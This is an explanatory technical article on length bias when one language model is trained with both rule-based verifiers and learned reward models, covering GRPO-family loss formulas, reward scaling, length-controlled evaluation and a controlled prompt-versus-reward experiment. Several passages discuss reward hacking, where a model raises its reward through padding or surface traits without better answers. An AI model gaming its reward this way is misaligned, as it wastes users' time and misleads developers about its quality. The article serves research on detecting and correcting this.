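# Length bias in training that mixes rule-based checkers with learned reward models

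## Two kinds of reward in one model, and what it means for length to carry over

Length bias is the tendency of a reward to score longer answers higher than their quality warrants. Developers who turn a raw language model into a chat assistant often train it with two kinds of reward. Programs check the answers to math and coding problems, and a separate model, fitted to people's preferences, scores answers that no program can check. Either kind of reward can make the assistant write more. Because both train the same assistant, if it learns to write longer answers under one reward, it may also do so on tasks that only the other reward scores. Carry-over is a change in length on one kind of task caused by training on another kind.

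### From raw model to chat assistant

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but doesn't consistently answer questions. Post-training teaches it to do so. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to a collection of prompts. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. How strongly an answer counts depends on its advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected.

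The scorer can be a rule-based verifier, a program that checks answers. For a math problem, it compares the final result with a stored reference, and for a coding problem, it runs the submitted program on unit tests. Training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It works only where a program can recognize a correct answer.

Most of what people ask a chat assistant has no answer that a rule-based checker can verify, so developers use a learned reward model. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people preferred, and train a model to give the preferred answer a higher score. The model can then score far more new answers than people could. Training the assistant with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A generative reward model is a variant that writes out a judgement before it gives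 a score.

Both scorers approximate what developers want, and they fail in different ways. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe each as a lossy compression. A verifier checks only the result, so a correct answer earns the same score whether the model reached it by sound working or a lucky guess. A reward model combines many qualities into one number, and surface traits that correlated with approval in its training data, such as length, can come to dominate that number.

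It also matters whether "length" refers to the final answer that the user reads or includes the thinking trace, the reasoning that many current models write first. The two can differ greatly in length. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had to write a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It produced 7,430 tokens of thinking and then a correct solution of 103 tokens. The total token count for that response is a very poor measure of how much the user had to read.

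### One math prompt and one chat prompt

Suppose two prompts appear in the same training batch, and the first asks for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers. The model writes a thinking trace and a final answer that ends in 10,000. The verifier extracts that number, compares it with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1. It would have returned 0 for 9,900. A correct answer earns 1 whether the working takes three lines or three pages.

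The other prompt is a question about how to tell a landlord that you are moving out early. The training software has no reference answer to compare the reply with, so it passes the prompt and the reply to the reward model, which might return 2.3 for a 150-word reply. If the people who chose between replies for the preference data tended to pick the longer one, the reward model may return 3.1 for a 400-word reply that makes the same points. Reinforcement learning then favors the higher-scoring reply, and replies to chat prompts get longer.

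Real pipelines do this sorting on a large scale. The team behind Olmo 3, a family of fully open models, describes its version in *Olmo 3* (2025). Each of roughly 100,000 prompts belongs to a domain, and the domain determines the scorer:

- For math, a program normalizes the answer, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0.
- For code, the software runs test cases, and the reward is either the share that pass or 1 only if all of them do.
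- For instructions with checkable constraints, a set of functions tests whether the response meets every one.
- For open-ended chat, a second language model acts as judge and gives a score between 0 and 1.

The final run drew on all the domains in roughly equal parts. DeepSeek's recipe in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) likewise merges reasoning, agent and chat training into a single stage. Reasoning and agent tasks receive rule-based rewards with a length penalty, while a generative reward model scores general tasks against a rubric written for each prompt. Other developers apply the two kinds of reward one after the other. Mixed training here means using both kinds on one model, whether in the same run or in successive stages. Yin, Fu and colleagues note in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) that production pipelines often combine the two, although most controlled studies have examined them separately.

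Under such routing, a biased reward model never scores the math answer. Any bonus it gives for extra paragraphs affects only the letter to the landlord, while the rule-based checker gives the sum of odd numbers a 1 or 0.

### Separate scorers, shared weights

Length can carry over between chat and math, even though different scorers judge them, because one model produces both. The reply to the landlord and the working for the sum come from the same weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. An update that makes long chat replies more probable changes some of the weights the model uses on math, and nothing in the routing confines the effect to chat. Likewise, an update that rewards a long and successful piece of math reasoning changes some of the weights the model uses in chat.

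The effect may not spread, because a model can learn to tell the two kinds of prompt apart and write at length for only one of them. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) reports that the long reasoning a model learns through RLVR does not generalize well to open-ended tasks such as outlining an essay or planning meals. This finding concerns the benefit of the reasoning more than its token count, but it is a reason not to assume transfer. Wang, Tian and colleagues stress the opposite possibility, that shortcuts learned on one task can generalize to others, though much of their concern is with more serious behaviour than wordiness. How far length spreads has to be measured, and what to measure depends on the route by which it spreads.

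Length can carry over between kinds of prompt, so that training on chat prompts changes how much the model writes on math prompts, or training on math prompts changes the length of its chat replies. The shared weights are the only link. Detecting this requires comparing lengths on math prompts between runs that differ in their chat training, or lengths on chat prompts between runs that differ in their math training.

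Length can also carry over between the final answer and the thinking trace of a single response. A developer may give the reward model only the final answer, because the user sees nothing else. The score still applies to the whole response, so training reinforces the tokens of the trace along with those of the answer, and the trace can grow even though it is not part of the reward model's input. The two parts can also grow at different rates. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained one model on verifiable and general tasks together, and the answer part of its responses to general tasks kept getting longer during training. Measuring only the traces would not have revealed this growth.

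The remaining way for length to carry over is through text passed between training stages. Developers often use one model's outputs as fine-tuning examples for another, or for a later version of the same model. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of agent work. The specialists then wrote training data for their domains, and the final model was trained on that data before the merged stage of reinforcement learning. If a specialist has learned to write long traces, the final model learns to copy them. Supervised fine-tuning does not correct for this, since it gives every token of an example the same weight, as the post-training survey by Wang and colleagues states formally. Keeping only responses with correct answers does not help either, because a correct response of 8,000 tokens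 passes the filter as easily as one of 800. A model can thus keep writing long responses after the reward that produced them is no longer in use, and a developer who inspects only the rewards of the current stage will not find the cause.

These routes can operate together. A chat reward might lengthen the model's traces on chat prompts, the model might then write longer traces on math prompts too, and those math traces might be used as fine-tuning data for the next model.

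### Length that earns accuracy and length that earns only reward

Longer outputs can be better, because a model needs room to work through a hard problem step by step. Much of the recent progress on math and code came from training that let traces grow. Length is useful if removing it would make the answer worse, and useless if it raises the reward, or at least doesn't lower it, without improving the answer. Either kind can carry over. If chat training makes math traces longer and math accuracy also rises, developers may welcome the change.

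On checkable tasks, one can try to tell the two apart, though simple comparisons mislead. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as traces get longer, and that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones. But harder problems lead to both more reasoning and more errors, so this pattern alone does not show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

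Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, avoid this problem by holding the trace fixed. They cut a finished trace at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from each shortened version, and looked for the earliest point at which accuracy reached its maximum. Across six open reasoning models and four groups of benchmarks, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy with the full trace was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. They chose each peak in hindsight from a small number of samples, which probably inflates it somewhat, so both figures should be treated as high estimates. The surplus thinking can have little effect, or it can lead the model away from an answer it already had. On MATH500, a set of mostly manageable math problems, 78.8% of the thinking came after the peak, but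 accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the surplus was smaller, at 61.4%, but accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

Results on code are similarly mixed. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. On HumanEval Pro, thinking raised the share of solved tasks from 71.1% to 76.5%, but the gain was statistically significant in only two of five runs. On MBPP Pro, the share rose from 68.1% to 69.5%, which was not significant in any run, and the model used a median of more than 2,000 thinking tokens per task. When the researchers kept only the first half of each stored trace and had the model write its solution from that, they found no significant loss of correctness. The test could have missed a small loss, but the result limits how much the second half can have contributed.

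Chat has no such test, because it has no independent measure of correctness to compare with length. In *A Long Way To Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length, and found that it reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF brought over the fine-tuned starting model. Language models judged that improvement, and they may also favor longer responses. The researchers also concede that people may have good reason to prefer longer and more informative answers. The same difficulty appears in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where responses grew during training from about 1,900 tokens to about 4,900 on legal questions, and from about 2,400 to about 4,900 on finance questions, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses, depending on the run, and a response that stops mid-sentence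 is hard to count as a gain for the reader. The researchers could not determine whether the growth was useful elaboration, padding or exploitation of the reward.

### What surplus length costs

In production, each token a model generates adds to the provider's costs and the user's wait, which is the starting point of *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026). Long responses also slow training. Responses in the Olmo 3 reasoning runs averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team needed 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. A length bias that reaches the math prompts therefore makes every later experiment slower and more expensive. Extra length in the final answer also makes readers search for the few sentences they need.

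Surplus length also distorts the evaluations that might detect it. A common measure of chat quality is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually another language model, prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports how this rate changes with length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4, compared with its own standard answers, won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper's length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It uses a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets the length difference to zero. With this control, the concise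 and detailed versions win 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and human votes on the public site Chatbot Arena rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

The adjustment relies on answers of varying length to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate can be wrong for a model that doesn't produce both long and short answers, and a strong length bias may well produce such a model. The adjustment also corrects only the score, so a model with a high length-controlled win rate can still write replies three times as long as users want. The win rate also doesn't measure anything about the model's thinking traces on math.

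## How each reward lengthens answers, and what mixing weights do

A learned reward model can lengthen answers directly through its scores. A rule-based verifier's scores don't depend on length, but the formula that turns them into training updates can still treat long and short answers differently. When both rewards train one model, that formula also determines how much each reward counts.

### Length in learned reward models

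Much of the early evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Average answer length rose during training on all three sets of preference data they used: from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; from 203 to 257 on Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a set of synthetic conversations.

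To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, only 2% of the total gain in reward came from improvement at a given length, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. Improvement at a given length accounted for 27% of the gain on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

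The preference data leaned only slightly toward length. The longer answer won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models amplified this bias. The longer answer had won the great majority of the comparisons they predicted most confidently, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer.

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove the bias toward longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, one built on the older DeBERTa architecture and four newer ones. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, because a correct solution can be padded and stay correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and for each problem the researchers kept one correct solution and one incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words.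 The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If length had no effect, the rate would be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
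|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the two solutions had similar lengths, but picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was much longer. The four newer models show the opposite bias. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, padding a correct solution cut its win rate by 25 percentage points, and a shorter wrong solution then beat it in more than 40% of comparisons. Some of that drop may be due to a small model's clumsy rewriting, but the researchers' attempted correction suggests that verbosity was the main cause.

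The correction changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes from a response just before it produces a score. The researchers averaged the activations for verbose correct solutions, did the same for concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *p* that tracks verbosity. For a new response with activations *h*, they removed the component along that direction:

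h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

The reward model then computes its score from what is left. This operation, called nulling, needs no retraining. It raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on verbose solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was small and not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 46.6%, which suggests that its earlier success came from length alone. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

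A reward model that penalizes padding in math may still give longer chat responses higher scores. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues had five reward models each score 64 responses to each of 512 chat prompts from AlpacaEval. Among responses to the same prompt, reward and length were positively correlated for four of them. The correlation was 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized verbose math solutions, and −0.06 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, the exception. These correlations are weak, and the longer responses may have been better. Nulling a direction fitted to other AlpacaEval prompts reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04.

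An older correction from another group fits one relation between length and reward across all prompts. It removed most of the correlation when the researchers pooled the prompts, but left an average correlation of 0.12 within prompts. The remaining correlation matters for training with GRPO, which compares each response only with others to the same prompt. The researchers used the corrected scores to select among existing responses, not to train a language model, so the scores' effect on the length of a trained model's replies is still unknown.

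### Length in the loss formula

Apart from any benefit of longer reasoning, training on a verifier's scores can lengthen answers because of the way the training algorithm averages over tokens. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. GRPO needs no critic. The model writes a group of *G* responses to one prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the expected score. The advantage of response *i*, which has reward Rᵢ, is

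Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std(R) is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Every token of the response receives this advantage. Training then maximizes

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*, and ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token *t*, divided by the probability the model gave that token when it wrote the response. Clipping limits how far one update can move that probability. The factor 1/|oᵢ| averages over the tokens of a response, so a long response and a short one have the same total weight.

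If three of four responses to a math prompt are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If the wrong response is 1,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is 0.00173, before the constant factor 1/G. If it is 4,000 tokens long, the penalty per token is a quarter of that, 0.00043.

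Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a length bias in GRPO. It penalizes each token less when a wrong answer is long, which favors length, and reinforces each token more when a correct answer is short, which favors brevity. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) states that training only on correct responses tends to shorten outputs, while training only on wrong ones tends to lengthen them.

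The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by response length. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the wrong answer's advantage becomes −0.75, and each of its tokens receives the same penalty whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 4,000.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on math questions with a rule-based verifier. Responses grew under both algorithms at first, as the reward rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward's progress slowed, but leveled off under Dr. GRPO. On test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy was similar. Since length also rose under Dr. GRPO, which corrects the bias, the bias explains only part of the growth. The comparison also changed both divisions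 at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

The problem also occurs in PPO implementations. PPO's published formula does not divide by response length, but the researchers found that division in all five open-source implementations they examined, including the widely used TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. Training with a learned reward model in such code produces the same length effect. On chat prompts, however, dividing by length can work against a reward model's bias toward long replies. If the longest reply scores highest, its positive advantage is spread over more tokens, so each token is reinforced less.

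### Token-level loss and the length limit

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes a different change. It keeps the division by the group's standard deviation but sums the terms for all tokens in the group and divides by their total number, so each token has the same weight whichever response it belongs to. The developers had found that GRPO's averaging gave too little weight to good reasoning in long responses and too little punishment to the gibberish and repetition that often filled very long ones. With the token-level loss, they saw healthier growth in length, though accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, rose by only one percentage point.

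DAPO also deals with responses that are cut off at the maximum length. By default, such a response earns a low reward because it has no final answer, even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering leaves these responses out of the loss. When the developers added it to plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%. But filtering also removes a restraint on length, because the model is no longer penalized for running past the limit.

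A gradual penalty restores some of that restraint. In DAPO's main experiment, a response could use up to 16,384 tokens without penalty. Over the next 4,096 tokens, the penalty went linearly from 0 to −1. The correctness reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty range, earned 0.5. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The developers added the techniques one at a time, so each gain depends on the techniques already in place.

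The token-level loss does not keep responses short by itself. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math using DAPO's loss without its overlong penalty. The model's responses to AIME 2024 averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and its accuracy was 19.5%. The best run with a length penalty reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. The extra reasoning still had some value: when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often in models that wrote longer responses, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or had fallen.

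### A batch with one chat prompt and one math prompt

The following example uses hypothetical scores and applies the GRPO formula to them. The numbers do not come from a training run.

Suppose a batch contains one chat prompt and one math prompt, each with four responses. The reward model scores the chat answers 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and each answer is longer than the one before. The scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.0224, which gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. All four math answers are correct and earn a reward of 1. Each reward equals the group's mean, so all four advantages are zero.

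The whole update therefore comes from the chat prompt, and it makes the longest answer more probable. The math prompt does not counter this, because even if the math answers get longer as a side effect, their advantages stay at zero as long as they remain correct.

A developer might try to reduce the influence of chat by dividing the reward model's scores by 20, a divisor that one controlled experiment on mixed training used. The scores become 0.025, 0.026, 0.027 and 0.028. Each is now 20 times closer to the mean, but the standard deviation is also 20 times smaller. The advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The same cancellation occurs for any positive multiplier:

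(cRᵢ − c·mean(R)) / (c·std(R)) = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation and each prompt has only one scorer, rescaling a reward source has no effect. For example, weighting the chat reward at 0.05 and the math reward at 1 produces the same updates as weighting them equally. In practice, the cancellation is not quite exact, because code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. This matters only if the spread of scores is close to the size of that constant.

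The division also makes small differences count as much as large ones. If two of the four math answers had been wrong, the advantages would have been 1 for the correct ones and −1 for the others. The chat answers' rewards differ by at most 0.06, yet the best and worst have advantages larger than 1 in magnitude. If a reward model gives several replies nearly equal scores and the small differences come from length, GRPO trains on those differences as strongly as on large ones.

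### What changes the balance

The number of prompts from each source does affect the balance, since every prompt contributes its own group. But a group contributes nothing if all its rewards are equal, which happens often with a verifier and rarely with a learned reward model that gives fractional scores. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers are right or all are wrong is

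pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

Based on measured solve rates for 215,608 math problems, an estimated 44% of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all incorrect, and so wouldn't affect the model. If that rate held in a batch split evenly between math and chat, and scores varied within every chat group, math would supply only about 36% of the groups that do affect it.

This share can drift during training even if the prompt mix stays the same. In *DAPO*, the proportion of prompts that the model always answered correctly kept rising. In a mixed run, that would leave a growing part of each update to the chat reward. DAPO fills each batch with useful groups by sampling more prompts and discarding those whose answers are all correct or all wrong. A developer can keep the math prompts' share of active groups constant by applying this procedure to them separately.

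Depending on the loss, the number of tokens also affects how much each kind of prompt counts in training. Under GRPO's original formula, each response has the same total weight, so a 10,000-token math response counts as much as a 500-token chat reply. With Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, the math response contributes 20 times as many equally weighted tokens, though their effects on the model partly cancel. DAPO's published formula divides by the number of tokens in each prompt's group of responses, so each prompt has the same total weight. Code that divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead gives more weight to the kind of prompt with longer responses.

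Length terms inside a group can have an even stronger effect, because they change how the responses rank. Suppose the four chat answers are 200, 300, 400 and 500 words long:

- With a penalty of 0.01 per 100 words, the scores become 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. The advantages are the same as with no penalty.
- With a penalty of 0.02 per 100 words, every score is 0.46, and all the advantages are zero.
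- With a penalty of 0.03 per 100 words, the scores become 0.44, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.41. The shortest answer now has the advantage of 1.34, and the longest has −1.34.

The change would be less abrupt with real scores, which do not follow length so exactly. But the example shows why a modest penalty can have no effect and a slightly larger one can reverse the direction of training. NVIDIA added similar length terms to the reward for Nemotron 3 Nano.

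A length term can also make a math group affect training when it otherwise would not. If four correct math answers earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 because the last ran slightly over a length threshold, their advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. A reward of 0.5 for the long answer would give the same advantages. DAPO would discard this group before training because all four answers are correct. If only correct answers carry a length penalty, wrong answers still lower the group's average reward, and *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the length comparison too harsh on correct answers.

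### When the scale of a reward matters

The scale of a reward matters whenever another term is combined with it in the same group's scores. If a developer divides the reward model's scores by 20 but leaves a length penalty of 0.01 per 100 words unchanged, the penalty outweighs the differences in score, and the shortest chat answer gets the highest reward. Scale also matters when a developer adds a verifier's score to a reward model's score for the same response, because GRPO normalizes the sum, which preserves the relative size of its parts.

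Scale also matters when the algorithm does not divide by each group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits this division. Other methods normalize across the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. The table extends the hypothetical example to a batch in which two of the four math answers are correct. In the table, the batch-wide method subtracts each prompt's mean, then divides by the standard deviation of all eight results.

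| Division applied to the advantage | Longest chat answer | Longest chat answer, chat scores divided by 20 | Correct math answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.0015 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 0.085 | 0.0042 | 1.41 |

Without the group-level division, the chat answers have little influence because their scores are close together. Dividing those scores by 20 makes their influence 20 times smaller still. Batch-wide normalization doesn't prevent this, because it divides the chat and math scores by the same number.

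PPO with a learned critic is similarly sensitive to scale. It calculates advantages from the difference between the reward and the critic's predictions. If chat rewards become 20 times smaller, the critic learns to predict smaller values and its errors shrink too. Chat then has less influence relative to math, even if the code normalizes advantages across the batch.

Singhal and colleagues found some evidence that rescaling the reward affects answer length under PPO. In one variant, they subtracted a running average from the reward and divided the result by the reward's running standard deviation. Answers on WebGPT then averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO, and language model judges preferred them 49% of the time. The effect was smaller on the other two datasets, with length falling from 94 to 82 tokens on RLCD and from 257 to 249 on Stack. Much of the difference may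 come from the training objective's fixed-strength penalty for moving away from the starting model, because rescaling changed the size of the reward relative to that penalty. They trained with one reward at a time, so they did not measure how rescaling affects a mixture.

In these settings, the choice of reward model can change the balance between chat and math, because reward models use very different numerical scales. Fein and colleagues reported that the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2 was 10.68 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.81 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. If the gaps in a training run were similar, switching from the AllenAI model to the Skywork model under Dr. GRPO would make the chat advantages nearly four times as large, with the same prompts and stated weights.

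## A controlled test: swapping prompts and rewards independently

When a developer adds chat training to a model that already trains on math, the prompts and the reward usually change together. If the model's math answers then get longer, either change could be the cause. To separate the two, Yin and colleagues trained the same base model on math, web or chat prompts, with either a verifier or a learned reward model, and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. Training on chat with the reward model changed the typical length of math answers little. Models trained with a verifier wrote shorter chat answers than the base model on one benchmark, but the base model often failed to stop writing, which complicates that comparison.

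The paper first appeared as *GRLO* in May 2026. Its abstract presented chat training as an efficient way to improve math and coding as well. The revised version is organized around the comparison of prompts and rewards.

### Three sets of prompts, two kinds of reward

The starting point was Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that had gone through pretraining but not post-training. The researchers drew about 5,000 prompts from each of three collections:

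- The math prompts come from MATH, a set of competition problems with reference answers.
- The web prompts come from WebInstruct, which gathers questions on many subjects from the web. One asks how much work friction does when someone drags a 150 kg mass for 10 meters. A language model compares each response with the reference answer, so the verifier for these prompts is not purely rule-based.
- The chat prompts come from UltraFeedback. In one, a user wants affordable accommodation in Hong Kong, and in another, a teacher wants help with a science project.

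The learned reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, whose developers had curated its preference data carefully. It can score responses to all three kinds of prompt, but a verifier cannot score chat, so the design has five combinations of prompts and reward. The two math runs, one with a verifier and one with the reward model, used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward.

The researchers also trained on two mixtures. In one, the reward model scored both math and chat prompts. In the other, the verifier scored web prompts and the reward model scored chat prompts, so one model learned from both kinds of reward. To combine the two rewards, they divided the reward model's scores by 20, which matters because PPO, their training algorithm, is sensitive to reward scale.

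Each run went through its prompts 15 times, in 60 rounds of 1,024 responses. Training included no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Apart from the reward, only a limit of 3,072 tokens per response restrained length. The model ran in non-thinking mode, so any working it did was part of the answer a user would read.

### Math answers stayed the same length, and chat answers did not

On MATH500, the base model's median response was 466 tokens long. After training, every run's median was between 433 and 557 tokens, including that of the run trained only on chat prompts with the reward model. That run's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost as high as the 79.8% of the run trained on math with a verifier. The gain therefore did not depend on much longer responses. However, some of the chat prompts did involve math. A language model labeled 4.4% of them, roughly 220, as mathematics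 or statistics.

Chat answers varied much more. The base model's median on AlpacaEval was 668 tokens. The table gives the medians after training.

| Training prompts | Verifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 434–440 | 400 |
| Web | 434–440 | 528 |
| Chat | No run | 729 |

When training on math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model made chat answers slightly shorter. When training on web prompts, the same replacement made them about 90 tokens longer. The reward model therefore lengthened answers when it scored open-ended prompts but not when it scored math prompts. With the same reward model, training on chat prompts produced answers 82% longer than training on math prompts. Training on a mixture of the two gave a median of 665 tokens, closer to the chat run than to the math run.

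Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models, including ones from the Skywork family, give padded math solutions lower scores. If Skywork-Reward-V2 does the same, the model trained with it on math prompts may have learned to write shorter math answers and carried that over to chat. The experiment can't confirm this, because training with the verifier, which doesn't penalize padding, led to answers nearly as short.

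### Whether the judges simply preferred longer answers

The runs with longer chat answers also had higher win rates, so some of their advantage could come from length. The model trained on chat with the reward model won 68.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, and the model trained on math with a verifier won 30.8%. With length control, the win rates are 61.2% and 29.9%. The lead shrinks from 38.0 points to 31.3, so by this measure most of it does not come from length.

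The adjustment was not stable, though. It lowered the same run's win rate by 13.3 points after ten passes through the chat prompts, from 58.4% to 45.1%, but by only 7.6 points after fifteen. It lowered the win rate of the run that mixed math and chat by 14.1 points, although that run's median answer was shorter than the chat run's. Differences of several points in length-controlled win rates therefore warrant some caution.

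Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4's, has a related adjustment called style control. It corrects for markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, as well as for length. In simplified form, the probability that a model beats GPT-4 is

σ(s + β₁ · Δlength + β₂ · Δformatting)

where *s* is the model's strength relative to GPT-4, each Δ is a difference between the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficients β measure how strongly the judge's choices follow each feature. As with length control, setting the differences to zero gives the adjusted win rate.

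Style control lowered the win rates of the runs that included chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The run on chat prompts alone fell from 79.4% to 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for verifier training after the same adjustment. The models' ranking did not change.

Both benchmarks used Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. Yin and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under the new judge, the chat run's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the two verifier runs fell to 8.9% and 11.4%. The chat run was still clearly ahead, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the judge.

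### Both rewards at once, and one after the other

One run trained a single model on a mixture of web and chat prompts, using both the verifier and the reward model. Its chat answers were shorter than those from training on chat prompts with the reward model alone (a median of 802 tokens on Arena-Hard, compared with 970), and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was lower (43.6%, compared with 61.2%). Both figures were higher than those from training on web prompts with the verifier alone, which were 740 tokens and 35.1%. The mixed run's math answers stayed within the narrow length range of the other runs.

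The researchers also trained in two stages, each with 5,000 prompts and 15 passes. They used the verifier for math and web prompts and the reward model for chat prompts.

| Training | MATH500 accuracy | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Chat, then math | 80.4% | 52.2% | 80.2% |
| Chat, then web | 79.6% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
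| Math, then chat | 83.2% | 48.8% | 80.3% |
| Web, then chat | 80.0% | 50.1% | 81.6% |

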